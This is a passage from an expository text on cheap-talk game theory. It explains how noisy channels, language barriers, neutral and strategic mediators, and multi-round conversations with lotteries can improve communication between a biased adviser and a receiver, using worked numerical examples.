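Front-loading needs a practically unlimited supply of messages and a channel that replaces one valid message with another. A channel that only loses messages, as in the pigeon game, works just as well. The sender stays silent if the state is in the lowest interval and otherwise sends the message for the interval containing the state. At a bias of 1/10, losing one message in 126 gives the same intervals, actions and losses as before, with only two messages and silence.

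The error rate can also differ between messages. Suppose it varies continuously, from messages that almost always get through to messages that are usually scrambled. The sender can then use the unreliable messages for the lowest interval and reserve messages with error rates close to ε* for the other intervals. The sender must spread reports of the lowest interval over the remaining messages so that the receiver has the same doubt after each one.

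With this scheme, the receiver's expected loss can get as close as the parties like to b(1 − b)/3, so long as ε* is in the range of error rates. A few messages with a low enough error rate are enough to improve on direct talk, even if almost all messages are very unreliable. This reduces the need to know the bias when designing the channel, since the parties can pick messages with a suitable error rate afterwards. The result still assumes that an error produces a uniformly random message whatever the sender sent. Blume and colleagues left other kinds of error to later work.

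### A sender who may lack the words

Restricting the sender's messages can replace noise. In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2009) assume that the channel is perfect but that the sender doesn't always have every message available, perhaps because of a limited command of the language. Only the sender knows which messages are available. Suppose the bias is 1/10 and, with probability 125/126, the sender can choose between two messages and silence, but otherwise can only stay silent. A receiver who hears nothing again can't tell whether the state is very low or the sender lacked the words to report a higher one. The outcome is the same as with the noisy channel.

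Blume and Board prove that, for every positive bias at which communication can help, some distribution of available messages achieves the lowest possible loss. If the set of messages is infinite, a single distribution works for all of these biases. As with uneven error rates, the sender chooses messages that are available with the right probability.

Giovannoni and Xiong (2019), in *Communication under language barriers*, found that there are always language barriers whose best equilibrium is at least as good as any with a noisy channel, and sometimes better. In the standard model, the two are equally good if the error rate is right, because neither can do better than a mediator.

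These results depend on the receiver not knowing what the sender can say. If both parties knew that the sender had only two messages, the smaller vocabulary would only limit the number of intervals. It could not give the receiver a reason to act on a higher number after a low report.

### When the sender might not know the state

A receiver may also doubt whether the sender knows anything. The effect depends on whether the sender knows that they are uninformed.

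In a 1994 model by David Austen-Smith, the sender may or may not know the state, and only an informed sender can send a message. Informed senders stay silent when the state is low, so the receiver cannot tell them apart from uninformed ones. Blume and colleagues compare this model with their own. It is very similar to the scheme with lost messages, and it too allows communication at some biases where direct talk between an informed sender and the receiver would fail. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) likewise shows that uncertainty about whether the sender is informed can sometimes make the receiver better off.

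Noise in the sender's own information, rather than in the channel, can make communication worse if the sender can't tell when that information is wrong. In *An inexpert expert*, Carrasco, Carrasco and Yañez (2023) study an expert who observes a signal that may be totally uninformative. They find that this increases the conflict between the parties and makes communication less informative.

Noise in the expert's signal can act like a larger bias. Suppose the signal is the true state with probability 1 − ε and a random number otherwise. Both parties would then adjust the signal towards 0.5, so their best estimates of the state would cover a range of only 1 − ε. The expert would still want an action b above the estimate, so the bias relative to that range would be b/(1 − ε), which is larger than b. If a tenth of the signals were random, an expert with a bias of 0.10 would report as coarsely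 as one with a bias of 0.111 who always knew the state.

Noise in the channel avoids this because the sender knows the true state. The noise changes how the receiver interprets a low report without changing what the sender wants.

### Whether risk aversion is necessary

Squared losses make both parties risk averse, because the loss grows faster than the error. Some other ways to improve on direct talk depend on this risk aversion. For example, Krishna and Morgan's 2004 scheme, in which the parties talk for several rounds, uses the sender's risk aversion to get them to reveal more information.

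Blume and colleagues point out that noise can help even without risk aversion, when each party's loss is the distance between the action and the one they want. With such losses, the receiver chooses the median state instead of the average. In one example, the bias is 0.3 and the error rate is 30%. If senders with states below 0.15 give the low report, the receiver responds with 0.325 to a low report and 0.575 to a high one. A sender at 0.15 wants 0.45, which is halfway between these two actions, so this is an equilibrium.

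Direct talk would convey no information at this bias, so the receiver would choose 0.5. The noisy channel reduces the average distance between the receiver's choice and the receiver's ideal from 0.250 to 0.237, and the average distance between that choice and the sender's ideal from 0.340 to 0.338. The gains are small, but they don't require either party to be risk averse.

Risk aversion makes the strategic effect stronger. A very risk-averse receiver worries more about the small chance that a message is an error, and so chooses an action closer to 0.5. The receiver's actions then differ less between messages, so the sender gains less from exaggerating. But risk aversion also increases the receiver's loss from the errors themselves.

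### Noise when interests coincide

If the sender and receiver want the same action, noise has no dishonesty to prevent and can only destroy information.

With noise, even a sender and receiver who want the same thing can't keep the obvious code in which the message is the state. Suppose that the channel scrambles 10% of messages. A receiver who hears 0.90 would allow for possible error and choose 0.86, so a sender whose state was 0.90 would say 0.944 to get an action of 0.90. A receiver who expected this exaggeration would have to interpret the messages differently.

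A better code uses only a sparse set of messages, such as the Cantor set, which is what remains of the line from 0 to 1 after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece. This set has enough members to give every state its own message, but a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. The receiver can therefore recognise every error, and acts on the exact state when the message is genuine and chooses 0.5 when it isn't.

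The expected loss is then ε/12, the lowest any code can achieve. With an error rate of 10%, it is 0.0083. Front-loading does the opposite of this code and hides errors among the low reports. A sender and receiver with the same interests want the receiver to recognise errors, but a biased sender will be more honest if the receiver can't recognise them.

Errors can do more damage when the number of messages is limited. Suppose there are 11 equally likely states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and only 11 messages. Blume and colleagues give a condition under which an unbiased sender can still report every state separately, and in this example it requires an error rate of at most 1/9. Above that rate, the receiver moves the actions so far towards 0.5 that a sender at 0.1 would rather use the message for 0. Extra messages solve the problem, because the more messages go unused, the more likely an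 error is to produce one of them, and the receiver can then recognize it as an error.

### Good and bad equilibria at the same error rate

Setting the error rate to ε* allows the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it. The babbling equilibrium still exists. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* notes that every sender-receiver game has one, whether or not the channel is noisy. Noise also adds equilibria that direct talk doesn't have.

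Direct talk has only one outcome for each number of intervals, but noise generally creates a continuum, because each way of dividing the messages among the intervals gives a different outcome. At a bias of 1/10 and an error rate of 1/126, the boundary between two intervals can be anywhere from 0.298, when errors look like high reports, to 0.309, when they look like low ones.

| Equilibrium at b = 1/10 and ε = 1/126 | Receiver's expected loss |
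|---|---|
| Three intervals, errors look like low reports | 36.0/1200 |
| Two intervals, errors look like low reports | 37.6/1200 |
| Two intervals, errors look like high reports | 37.9/1200 |
| Babbling | 100/1200 |

Both equilibria with two intervals are worse than direct talk over a perfect channel. Front-loading alone isn't enough at this bias, because with two intervals the lowest action is already above 0.10 and the noise raises it further. To gain from the noise, the parties also have to use the third interval, which covers only 4% of states. If they kept to their usual two reports, the noise would leave both slightly worse off.

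In direct talk, the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best one for the receiver, but this can fail when the channel is noisy. At a bias of 1/10, an error rate of about 9.5% allows an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, which get shorter towards 0. The receiver's expected loss in it is about 37.4/1200, which is worse than with the two intervals of direct talk. With error rates above 20%, there are equilibria in which senders with the lowest states report them exactly and get their preferred action whenever the message arrives intact, but this extra detail about low states comes with many more errors.

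## The best any neutral mediator can do

Replacing some messages with random ones is only one way to garble a report. A mediator could also add more noise to some reports than to others, merge reports, or hold some back. There are too many possible schemes to check one by one whether any beats a loss of b(1 − b)/3, but every workable scheme must make the sender willing to tell the truth and the receiver willing to follow the advice. Goltsman and colleagues showed that these two requirements alone limit how low the receiver's loss can go.

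### What the mediator may do

The sender privately reports the state to the mediator. The mediator then recommends an action to the receiver and may pick the recommendation at random, with probabilities that depend on the report. Both parties know these probabilities in advance. The mediator can't check the report, the receiver can choose a different action, and no money changes hands.

The aim is to find the rule that minimizes the receiver's expected loss. If the parties choose the rule before anyone knows the state, the sender will want the same one, because the sender's expected loss is still the receiver's plus b².

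A sender who already knows the state may prefer another rule, but proposing it could reveal the state. *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* (Salamanca, 2026) studies this problem in a model with two states. If the sender would lie to a mediator who passed on every report, the sender can propose, in equilibrium, any rule under which the sender reports honestly and the receiver follows the mediator's recommendation. The receiver can take any other proposal as evidence of whichever state leads to an action the sender dislikes, which deters the sender from proposing it.

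### Why one report and one recommendation are enough

The mediator in this problem hears one report and makes one recommendation. By the revelation principle, the parties could not do better with coded messages, unreliable channels or many rounds of talk. As Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) state the principle in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, a mediator can reproduce the outcome of any communication system while the players report only their private information, hear only recommended actions, and are honest and obedient.

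In any equilibrium of any system, the sender has a plan for what to send in each state, and the receiver has a plan for how to act on whatever arrives. A mediator can carry out both plans by asking the sender for the state, simulating the sender's message and any noise, and recommending the action the receiver would have taken.

If the sender could gain by lying to this mediator, they could also have gained in the original system by behaving as if the state were different. The receiver has no reason to disobey either. In the original system, the recommended action was the best response to everything the receiver had heard. The receiver learns less from the recommendation, since several histories may lead to the same action, but an action that is best after each of those histories is also best when the receiver doesn't know which one occurred.

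Sugaya and Wolitzky credit the most general version of the principle to a 1982 paper by Myerson, which covers one-shot games like this one. They show that the principle can fail when several players act over several periods and must behave rationally even after events that should never happen. That failure doesn't arise in the standard model, where only the sender has private information and only the receiver acts, just once. Any limit on what mediators can achieve therefore also applies to noisy channels, language barriers and conversations.

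### The two constraints

Write a for the recommended action. A rule is incentive compatible if it meets two conditions:

- **Honesty:** in every state θ, the sender's expected loss, the average of (a − θ − b)², is at least as low after reporting θ as after any other report.
- **Obedience:** every recommendation equals the average state given that the mediator has made it, or a = E[θ | a].

Obedience takes this form because, as in direct talk, the receiver's best response is the average state.

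Each condition is easy to meet alone. If the mediator recommended exactly θ, the receiver would obey but the sender would lie. If the mediator recommended θ + b, the sender would be honest in order to get their favourite action, but the receiver would subtract b from every recommendation. Always recommending 0.5 meets both conditions but gives the receiver no information about θ.

### What obedience implies

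When the receiver obeys, the error θ − a averages zero after every recommendation. The error is therefore uncorrelated with the recommendation, and the variance of the state splits into two parts:

1/12 = V + receiver's expected loss

The receiver's expected loss is 1/12 − V, where 1/12 is the variance of the state and V is the variance of the recommendations. A mediator who always recommends 0.5 has V = 0 and leaves the loss at 1/12. To reduce the loss, the mediator has to make the recommendations vary more, while keeping each one equal to the average of the states that lead to it. The need to keep the sender honest limits how large V can be.

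### What honesty implies

Let m(r) be the average recommendation after report r, and v(r) the variance of the recommendation after that report. A sender in state θ who reports r has an expected loss of

v(r) + (m(r) − θ − b)²

Let U(θ) be the sender's expected payoff from telling the truth in state θ, which is minus this loss with r = θ. Now raise the state slightly. If the sender kept the same report, the payoff would change at the rate 2(m(θ) − θ − b). The sender also changes the report to match the new state, but this has no first-order effect on the payoff, because the truthful report was already the best one. Adding up these changes from state 0 gives

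U(θ) = U(0) + 2 ∫₀^θ (m(s) − s − b) ds

So once the average recommendations are known, honesty determines how the sender's payoff changes from one state to the next. Only U(0), the payoff of the lowest type, remains undetermined.

The next step is to average U(θ) over all states. The change at state s affects the payoff in every higher state, and those make up a share 1 − s of the total:

average U = U(0) + 2 ∫₀¹ (m(s) − s − b)(1 − s) ds

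The term with s contributes −1/3 and the term with b contributes −b. Obedience supplies the term with m. The recommendations must average 1/2, like the state, and their covariance with the state must equal V. The average of s·m(s) is therefore V + 1/4, and the term with m comes to 1/2 − 2V. Altogether,

average U = U(0) + 1/6 − b − 2V

### The bound

There is a second way to write the sender's average payoff. It is minus the receiver's loss minus b², or V − 1/12 − b². Setting the two expressions equal and solving for V gives

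V = 1/12 − b(1 − b)/3 + U(0)/3

and so

receiver's expected loss = b(1 − b)/3 − U(0)/3

U(0) can't be above zero, because it is minus an average of squares. So no incentive compatible rule can bring the receiver's expected loss below b(1 − b)/3. A rule reaches this level exactly when U(0) = 0, meaning a sender in state 0 gets their favourite action, b, with certainty.

The loss over all states depends only on the payoff of the lowest type of sender, even though that type has zero probability. Goltsman and colleagues compare this result to the revenue equivalence theorem in auction theory, where a seller's expected revenue depends on who wins the object and on the payoff of the bidder who values it least. With a mediator, the lowest type's payoff is enough to determine the loss because the receiver must be willing to follow the mediator's recommendations.

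The formula holds for every incentive compatible rule, good or bad, so it can be checked against earlier results. At a bias of 0.10, the bound is 0.0300, and each arrangement adds a third of the lowest type's loss:

| Arrangement at b = 0.10 | Action in state 0 | Sender's loss in state 0 | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.50 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| Noise of 1/126, two intervals, errors look like low reports | 0.163 | 0.0040 | 0.0313 |
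| Direct talk, two intervals | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0308 |
| Noise of 1/126, three intervals, errors look like low reports | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0300 |

The formula also explains why noise can't help at biases of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. With N intervals in direct talk, a sender in state 0 gets an action that differs from b by 1/(2N) − Nb. The receiver's loss is therefore above the bound by

(1 − 2N²b)² / (12N²)

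Jain and Roy (2026) derive this gap in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* and show that it closes exactly once for each number of intervals N, at b = 1/(2N²).

With the best mediator, the receiver's loss from imperfect advice rises fastest when the bias b is small and levels off as b approaches 1/2. Suppose the bias will be either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, depending on future demand that neither party can observe yet. Without a forecast, the sender behaves as if the bias were 0.2, and the loss is 0.0533. If the receiver publishes an accurate forecast before the sender reports, the loss is either 0.03 or 0.07, which averages 0.05. So a receiver with the best mediator benefits from finding out how large the bias will be and making it public, even though the forecast doesn't reduce the average bias.

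At b = 1/2, the bound reaches 1/12, the loss with no information. For larger biases, b(1 − b)/3 falls again, but no rule can achieve a loss that low. For the sender to report honestly, the average recommendation must not fall as the state rises, or senders in two different states would want to swap reports. Since the recommendations average 1/2 over all states, the average recommendation in state 0 is at most 1/2. When b is above 1/2, the sender in state 0 therefore loses at least (b − 1/2)². Adding a third of this loss to b(1 − b)/3 raises the bound to exactly 1/12, so a mediator is useless. Goltsman and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that even an arbitrator with the power to impose a decision would ignore the sender.

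### A rule that reaches the bound

For any bias below 1/2, a fairly simple rule gives the lowest type action b with certainty. As before, let N be the smallest whole number for which 2bN² is at least 1. The mediator divides the states into N intervals, the lowest of which starts at 0. The upper ends of the intervals are

θᵢ = 2bi² − (2bN² − 1)(2i − 1)/(2N − 1), for i = 1, …, N

The mediator always recommends b after a report in the lowest interval. After a report in any other interval, it recommends b with a fixed probability μ and otherwise recommends that interval's midpoint.

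This is equivalent to the best noisy channel, with μ equal to the best error rate ε*. At a bias of 0.10, the formulas give the same three intervals, the same actions and the same 1/126 as the scheme of Blume and colleagues. The mediator deliberately makes some higher reports look like low ones, which the channel does by accident.

The parties no longer need to agree on a code in which almost every message means "low", since the sender states θ and the mediator chooses what to tell the receiver. But the mediator still has to know the sender's bias to set the boundaries and μ, and babbling remains an equilibrium.

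### A worked example with a bias of 0.3

Suppose the financial adviser's commission is so large that the adviser always wants the client to hold 30 percentage points more in stocks than is right for them. The client would learn nothing from talking to this adviser directly, so they would put half of their savings into stocks and have an expected loss of 0.083.

With a bias of 0.3, N is 2 and the boundary is at 2/15, or about 0.133. If the adviser reports a state below 0.133, the mediator always recommends 0.3. If the report is higher, the mediator recommends 17/30, or about 0.567, with probability 45/52, and 0.3 with probability 7/52, or about 0.135. Out of 60 clients, the mediator will on average recommend the following:

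| Adviser's report | Clients | Recommended 0.3 | Recommended 0.567 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.133 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.133 | 52 | 7 | 45 |

The client is willing to obey. A recommendation of 0.567 comes only after reports between 0.133 and 1, and the midpoint of that range is 0.567. A recommendation of 0.3 follows a low report in 8 cases out of 15 and a high one in the other 7. The average state is 0.067 in the low cases and 0.567 in the high ones, so the client's best response is

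(8 · 0.067 + 7 · 0.567)/15 = 0.3

The adviser is willing to tell the truth. A low report always leads to an action of 0.3, while a high report leads to 0.567 most of the time and 0.3 otherwise. The adviser therefore prefers to report high whenever the action they want is closer to 0.567 than to 0.3. The midpoint is 0.433, the action the adviser wants when the state is 0.133, so they prefer the low report below that state and the high report above it.

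The mediator recommends 0.3 a quarter of the time and 0.567 otherwise. These recommendations average 0.5, and their variance is

V = (1/4)(3/4)(0.567 − 0.3)² = 0.0133

The client's expected loss is 0.0833 − 0.0133 = 0.07, which equals the bound, 0.3 · 0.7/3. The adviser's expected loss also falls, from 0.173 to 0.16.

This improvement leaves the 7 clients out of 60 who get the wrong recommendation worse off. The right answer for them is 0.567 on average, but the mediator recommends 0.3. If the mediator tried to spare most of them by recommending 0.3 after only 5% of high reports, a client who heard 0.3 would expect a state of 0.19 and act on that. Advisers with states just below 0.133 would then report high, because 0.567 would be closer to what they wanted than 0.19. If the mediator recommended 0.3 after 30% of high reports, the client would choose 0.40 instead, and advisers with states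 just above 0.133 would start to report low.

A mediator who took the client's side would also be tempted to break the rule. After hearing a high report, the mediator could help that client by recommending 0.567 every time. Once advisers expected this, they would no longer admit to low states. So the mediator has to stick to the announced probabilities, even when the draw leads to a recommendation they know is wrong.

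### Why the mediator has to randomise

A mediator who only relays or censors the sender's reports can't improve on direct talk. Censoring could mean rounding a report to the nearest tenth or telling the receiver only whether the state is above some level. Goltsman and colleagues point out that the sender could do this filtering without help.

If a mediator never randomises, each report leads to one recommendation, and by choosing a report the sender chooses from a list of actions that the receiver is willing to take. The sender could instead name the chosen action directly to the receiver, who would draw the same conclusion as from the mediator's recommendation and take the action, so the outcome is also an equilibrium of direct talk. Such a mediator therefore cannot reduce the loss below 37/1200 at a bias of 0.10, and can convey no information at a bias of 0.3.

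Censorship can be useful when both parties have private information. The mediator may then need both parties' reports to decide what to hold back, which neither party could do alone. In the standard model, only the sender has private information, so every rule that improves on direct talk must be random for some reports.

Randomness isn't always enough either. In *Simple Mediation in a Cheap-Talk Game*, Ganguly and Ray (2023) show that a mediator who accepts only N different reports and makes only N different recommendations can't improve on direct talk with N intervals if the bias is small enough for that N. At a bias of 0.10, for example, a mediator with two reports and two recommendations can't get the loss below 37/1200, however they randomise, and needs a third recommendation to reach 36/1200. At a bias of 0.3, two recommendations are enough, because direct talk with two intervals isn't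 possible.

### Other rules that do equally well

The bound says what happens to the lowest type but leaves a lot of freedom elsewhere. Here is another optimal rule for a bias of 0.3:

| Report | Usual recommendation | Probability of recommending 0.30 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | 0.30 | – |
| 0.12 to 0.96 | 0.54 | 6.8% |
| Above 0.96 | 0.98 | 55.4% |

With this rule, a sender who reports a very high state is more likely to get 0.30 than 0.98. The sender accepts this gamble only when the state is above 0.96, because they then want an action above 1.26 and even 0.54 is far too low. A receiver who hears 0.30 still expects a state of 0.30. A sender in state 0 still gets 0.30 for certain, so the receiver's expected loss is again 0.07, even though the mediator now separates the very highest states from the rest.

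The mediator can always combine two optimal rules into a third by privately tossing a coin to decide which one to use. Under either rule, the sender does best by being honest and the receiver does best by following the recommendation, so this is still true when neither knows which rule applies. By changing the odds of the coin, the mediator can create a continuum of optimal rules.

Goltsman and colleagues don't describe all of these rules, but their result provides a quick test for any proposal. If the proposal meets the two constraints and always leads to action b when the state is 0, no mediator can do better. They used this test to show that Krishna and Morgan's 2004 proposal, a two-round conversation without a mediator, is also optimal when the bias is at most 1/8.

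## Getting the gain without a neutral mediator

If the parties don't know anyone they trust to act as a neutral mediator, they can sometimes do as well by talking to each other for longer, or by passing messages through someone with preferences of their own.

### A conversation with a lottery in it

In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) let the sender and receiver talk for more than one round. Extra rounds don't help if only the sender talks, since the sender could put everything into one message. They become useful when the parties insert a chance event between two of the sender's statements.

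The chance event is a jointly controlled lottery. Suppose the parties want something to happen with probability 4/9. They each name a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, add the two numbers, and subtract 9 if the sum is above 9. The event happens if the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If either the client or the adviser picks at random, all nine results are equally likely whatever the other picks. Neither can shift the odds alone, so they don't need a third party to run the lottery.

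With a bias of 1/10, the conversation goes like this:

1. The adviser says whether the state is below 0.2. At the same moment, both parties name their numbers.
2. If the adviser said "below", the client chooses 0.1.
3. If the adviser said "above", the lottery ends the talk with probability 4/9, and the client chooses 0.6.
4. Otherwise, the adviser says whether the state is below 0.4, and the client chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

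Out of 90 clients, the outcomes are on average:

| What the client learns | Clients | Action | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 18 | 0.1 | 0.0033 |
| Above 0.2, then the talk ends | 32 | 0.6 | 0.0533 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.0033 |
| Above 0.4 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.0300 |

The client has no reason to deviate, because it always chooses the midpoint of the remaining range. The adviser has to be indifferent at two states, 0.4 and 0.2. At 0.4, the adviser wants 0.5, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.7, and so is indifferent between those two outcomes. At 0.2, the adviser wants 0.3. Saying "below" leads to 0.1, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.6 with probability 4/9, for a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, and otherwise to 0.3, for no loss. The average loss is 4/9 · 0.09 = 0.04, so the adviser is indifferent here too. Advisers prefer to say "above" at higher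 states and "below" at lower ones.

Weighting the squared errors by the number of clients gives an expected loss of 36/1200, or 0.03. No mediator can achieve a lower loss. Goltsman and colleagues' test confirms this, because an adviser in state 0 always gets their favourite action, 0.1.

For smaller biases, the first branch needs more detail. At a bias of 0.04, the sender first says whether the state is below 0.32. If it is, the sender then says whether it is below 0.08.

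### Why the talk has to end by chance

The risk of ending up at 0.6 keeps advisers with low states honest. If the talk always continued, an adviser with a state of 0.2 could say "above" and be sure of getting 0.3. Every adviser with a state over 0.1 would do the same. If the talk always ended after the first answer, the risk would be too high, and advisers with states up to 0.25 would say "below".

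The adviser must also give the first answer before knowing the lottery's outcome. If the parties ran the lottery first, the adviser would know which of these two situations they were in. Each would be an ordinary game of direct talk, so the client's expected loss would be at least 37/1200.

The parties need some discipline to follow this scheme. When the lottery ends the talk, the client knows only that the state is above 0.2 and has an average squared error of 0.053. One more answer would reduce the error to 0.023, and the adviser would on average gain as much. But if advisers expected the client to ask anyway, the risk that the client would choose 0.6 would no longer deter them from misreporting, and the first answer would become unreliable. Silence after the lottery is consistent with equilibrium, because a client who expects meaningless answers will ignore them. Even so, the two parties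 must pass up a conversation that both would, on average, like to have. A neutral mediator faces much the same temptation when the draw calls for a bad recommendation.

### Why conversation falls behind at a bias of 1/8

Goltsman and colleagues proved that a conversation with a fixed maximum number of rounds can match the best mediator only if the sender's bias b is at most 1/8 or at least 1/2. When b is at least 1/2, neither the conversation nor the mediator helps.

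To match the mediator, the conversation must always lead to action b when the state is 0. A mediator can also recommend b after some high reports, and the receiver can't tell these cases from the low ones. In a conversation, the receiver hears everything the sender says. Goltsman and colleagues show that the senders who get b must then be exactly those whose states lie below some cutoff. The receiver chooses the average of these states, which is half the cutoff, so the cutoff must be 2b.

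Now take a sender whose state is just below 2b. This sender wants an action of almost 3b but gets b, which is too low by almost 2b. They could instead talk like a sender with a higher state. The receiver would then be certain that the state was above 2b and would choose at least 2b. The sender can also talk in a way that keeps the action from going above 1/2 + b, the average of all states from 2b to 1. For honesty to be worthwhile, the prospect of 1/2 + b has to be at least as bad as b:

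(1/2 + b) − 3b ≥ 3b − b

This holds only if b is at most 1/8.

At a bias of 0.10, a sender near 0.2 wants an action of about 0.3. Exaggerating leads at worst to 0.6, which is 0.3 too high, while honesty leads to an action only 0.2 too low, so the threat of 0.6 can deter exaggeration. At a bias of 0.20, a sender near 0.4 wants about 0.6 and would get 0.2 for being honest. Exaggerating would lead to an action between 0.4 and 0.7, and the sender prefers anything in that range to 0.2, so the threat can't work.

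The proof covers only conversations with a limit on the number of rounds. Goltsman and colleagues expected the result to hold without a limit but could not prove it.

### Longer conversations between more opposed parties

Conversation can still be better than a single message when the bias is above 1/8. Krishna and Morgan found a second kind of equilibrium for this range, in which the sender first says whether the state is in the middle or at one of the extremes.

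Suppose the bias is 1/4, so that a single message conveys nothing. In a good version of this scheme, the middle runs from about 0.08 to 0.97, and the receiver responds to it with 0.52. If the sender says "extreme", a lottery ends the talk with probability 56%. If the talk ends, the receiver chooses 0.31, the average over both extremes combined. If it continues, the sender says which extreme it is, and the receiver chooses 0.04 or 0.98.

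Senders at the two ends accept this gamble for opposite reasons. A sender with a state of 0.08 wants the receiver to choose 0.33, so they hope the talk ends and the receiver chooses 0.31. A sender with a state of 0.97 wants 1.22, so they hope the talk continues. Each is indifferent between the gamble and having the receiver choose 0.52 for certain.

The receiver's expected loss is about 0.070, compared with 0.083 with no information and 0.0625 with the best mediator. The scheme does worse than the best mediator because a sender in state 0 wants 0.25 but gets either 0.31 or 0.04.

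Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, asked whether more rounds would help. They studied conversations in which the sender can end the talk at each round by sending one of two messages, and a lottery can end it if the sender doesn't. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), adding a round always improves on the best conversation of this kind, though the improvement can be very small. In their three-round example at a bias of 1/4, the receiver's loss is about 0.070, the same to three decimal places as with two rounds.

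In direct talk, parties with closer interests exchange more detailed messages. The pattern reverses in these conversations, where two rounds are enough for parties with close interests, but parties further apart can always benefit from another round.

Conversations of this kind convey nothing when the bias is above 1/√8. In the scheme with two extremes, the extremes shrink towards nothing as the bias rises, and the probability that the lottery ends the talk must approach 4b²/(1 − 4b²). This probability reaches 1 at b = 1/√8, so the sender would never get to reveal which extreme the state is in. Chen and colleagues give examples of conversations with a different structure and did not rule out that some of these do better. Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative conversation at biases above 1/√8, although a mediator can still help at any bias below 1/2.

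### An intermediary who leans the other way

The other substitute is a strategic mediator, who hears the sender's report and tells the receiver whatever serves the mediator's own interests, without committing to a rule in advance. Ivanov (2010) proved in *Communication via a strategic mediator* that for any sender bias, there is a strategic mediator who leaves the receiver as well off as the best neutral one.

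For the adviser with a bias of 0.3, the neutral mediator recommended a stock share of 0.3 after all low reports (below 2/15) and 7 in 52 high reports, and 0.567 after the other high reports. Suppose the adviser instead has to send the report through the client's cautious accountant, who wants the client's stock share to be 2/15, or 13.3 percentage points, lower than is right for the client.

After a high report, the accountant expects a state of 0.567 and would like the client to choose 0.433, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.567. The accountant is indifferent between these two recommendations, and so is willing to make the lower one 7 times out of 52. After a low report, the accountant expects a state of 0.067, would like an action below zero, and so always recommends 0.3. The adviser and the client face the same probabilities as with the neutral mediator, so they behave the same way,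 and the client's expected loss is again 0.07.

An accountant who wanted exactly what was best for the client would pass on every high report, and the gain would disappear. The cautious accountant sometimes gives a low recommendation after a high report, so the client reacts less strongly to low recommendations and the adviser loses less by sending a low report. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* applies the same idea to a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. A senior official whose bias is opposite to the junior's can help the minister by filtering the junior's reports.

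The accountant's bias doesn't have to be exactly right. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, studied chains of strategic intermediaries, and their *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) has formulas for a chain with one intermediary and two actions. For a sender with a bias of 0.3, they give:

| Intermediary's bias | Sender reports "low" below | High reports changed to low | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss |
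|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.200 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 only | 0.0833 |
| −0.150 | 0.100 | 7.4% | 0.25 and 0.55 | 0.0708 |
| −0.133 | 0.133 | 13.5% | 0.30 and 0.567 | 0.0700 |
| −0.100 | 0.200 | 37.5% | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.0733 |
| −0.067 | 0.267 | 100% | 0.50 only | 0.0833 |

Any bias between −0.200 and −0.067 gives some gain, provided all three parties know the bias and adjust to it. Outside this range, the equilibrium doesn't exist.

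For a sender with bias b between 1/8 and 1/2, the formulas give −(1 − 2b)/3 as the best intermediary's bias. A more biased sender needs a less biased intermediary, with a bias of −0.200 when b is 0.2 and −0.067 when b is 0.4. This is because the intermediary's bias has to be half the gap between the two actions, and the actions move closer together as the sender's bias grows.

### Why three actions need a different rule

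A strategic mediator can't always copy the neutral mediator's rule. At a bias of 0.10, the neutral rule has three actions, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.66, and sometimes replaces each of the higher two with 0.10. A strategic mediator would need a bias of −0.04 to be indifferent between 0.10 and 0.18 after a middle report, but the same mediator would need a bias of −0.28 to be indifferent between 0.10 and 0.66 after a high report.

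A mediator whose bias changed with the report would not solve the problem either. Someone who is indifferent between 0.10 and 0.66 wants 0.38, and so would rather recommend 0.18 than either of them. Ambrus and colleagues show that, in general, an intermediary randomises between at most two messages, and no other equilibrium action lies between the two actions those messages lead to.

The neutral mediator has other optimal rules, however, and one of them suits a mediator with a constant bias. It changes only middle reports:

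| Sender's report | Share of states | Usual recommendation | Probability of recommending 0.10 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.035 | 3.5% | 0.10 | – |
| 0.035 to 0.306 | 27.0% | 0.17 | 15.2% |
| Above 0.306 | 69.4% | 0.65 | 0% |

A mediator with a bias of −0.035 is willing to follow this rule. After a middle report, they expect a state of 0.170 and want 0.135, halfway between 0.10 and 0.17. After a high report, they want about 0.62, so they pass it on.

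The sender is willing to be honest as well. At a state of 0.035, they want 0.135 and are indifferent between the low and middle reports. At 0.306, they want 0.406 and are indifferent between the middle and high reports. The middle report usually gives them 0.17 but sometimes 0.10, for an average loss of 0.061, and the high report gives them 0.65, for the same loss. A sender in state 0 gets 0.10 for certain, so the receiver's expected loss is 0.03, the lowest possible.

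This mediator changes 4.1% of all reports, about five times the neutral mediator's rate of one in 126. But its changes are small, from 0.17 to 0.10, while most of the neutral mediator's changes are from 0.66 to 0.10.

### Chains of intermediaries

In all of these examples the mediator randomises. Ambrus and colleagues proved that a chain of intermediaries of any length can't improve communication in a pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. The sender could get the same result by talking to the receiver directly, as with a neutral mediator who never randomises.

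A chain of intermediaries can leave the receiver with less information than direct talk, because every intermediary has to be willing to pass the message on. If the sender's bias is 0.10, direct talk leads to an action of 0.15 or 0.65. An intermediary who hears the low report expects a state of 0.15 and prefers to pass it on if their own bias is at most 0.25. An intermediary with a bias of 0.80 would always claim to have heard the high report, and the receiver would learn nothing. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference in these equilibria. Moving an intermediary's bias further from the receiver's preferences can only remove equilibria.

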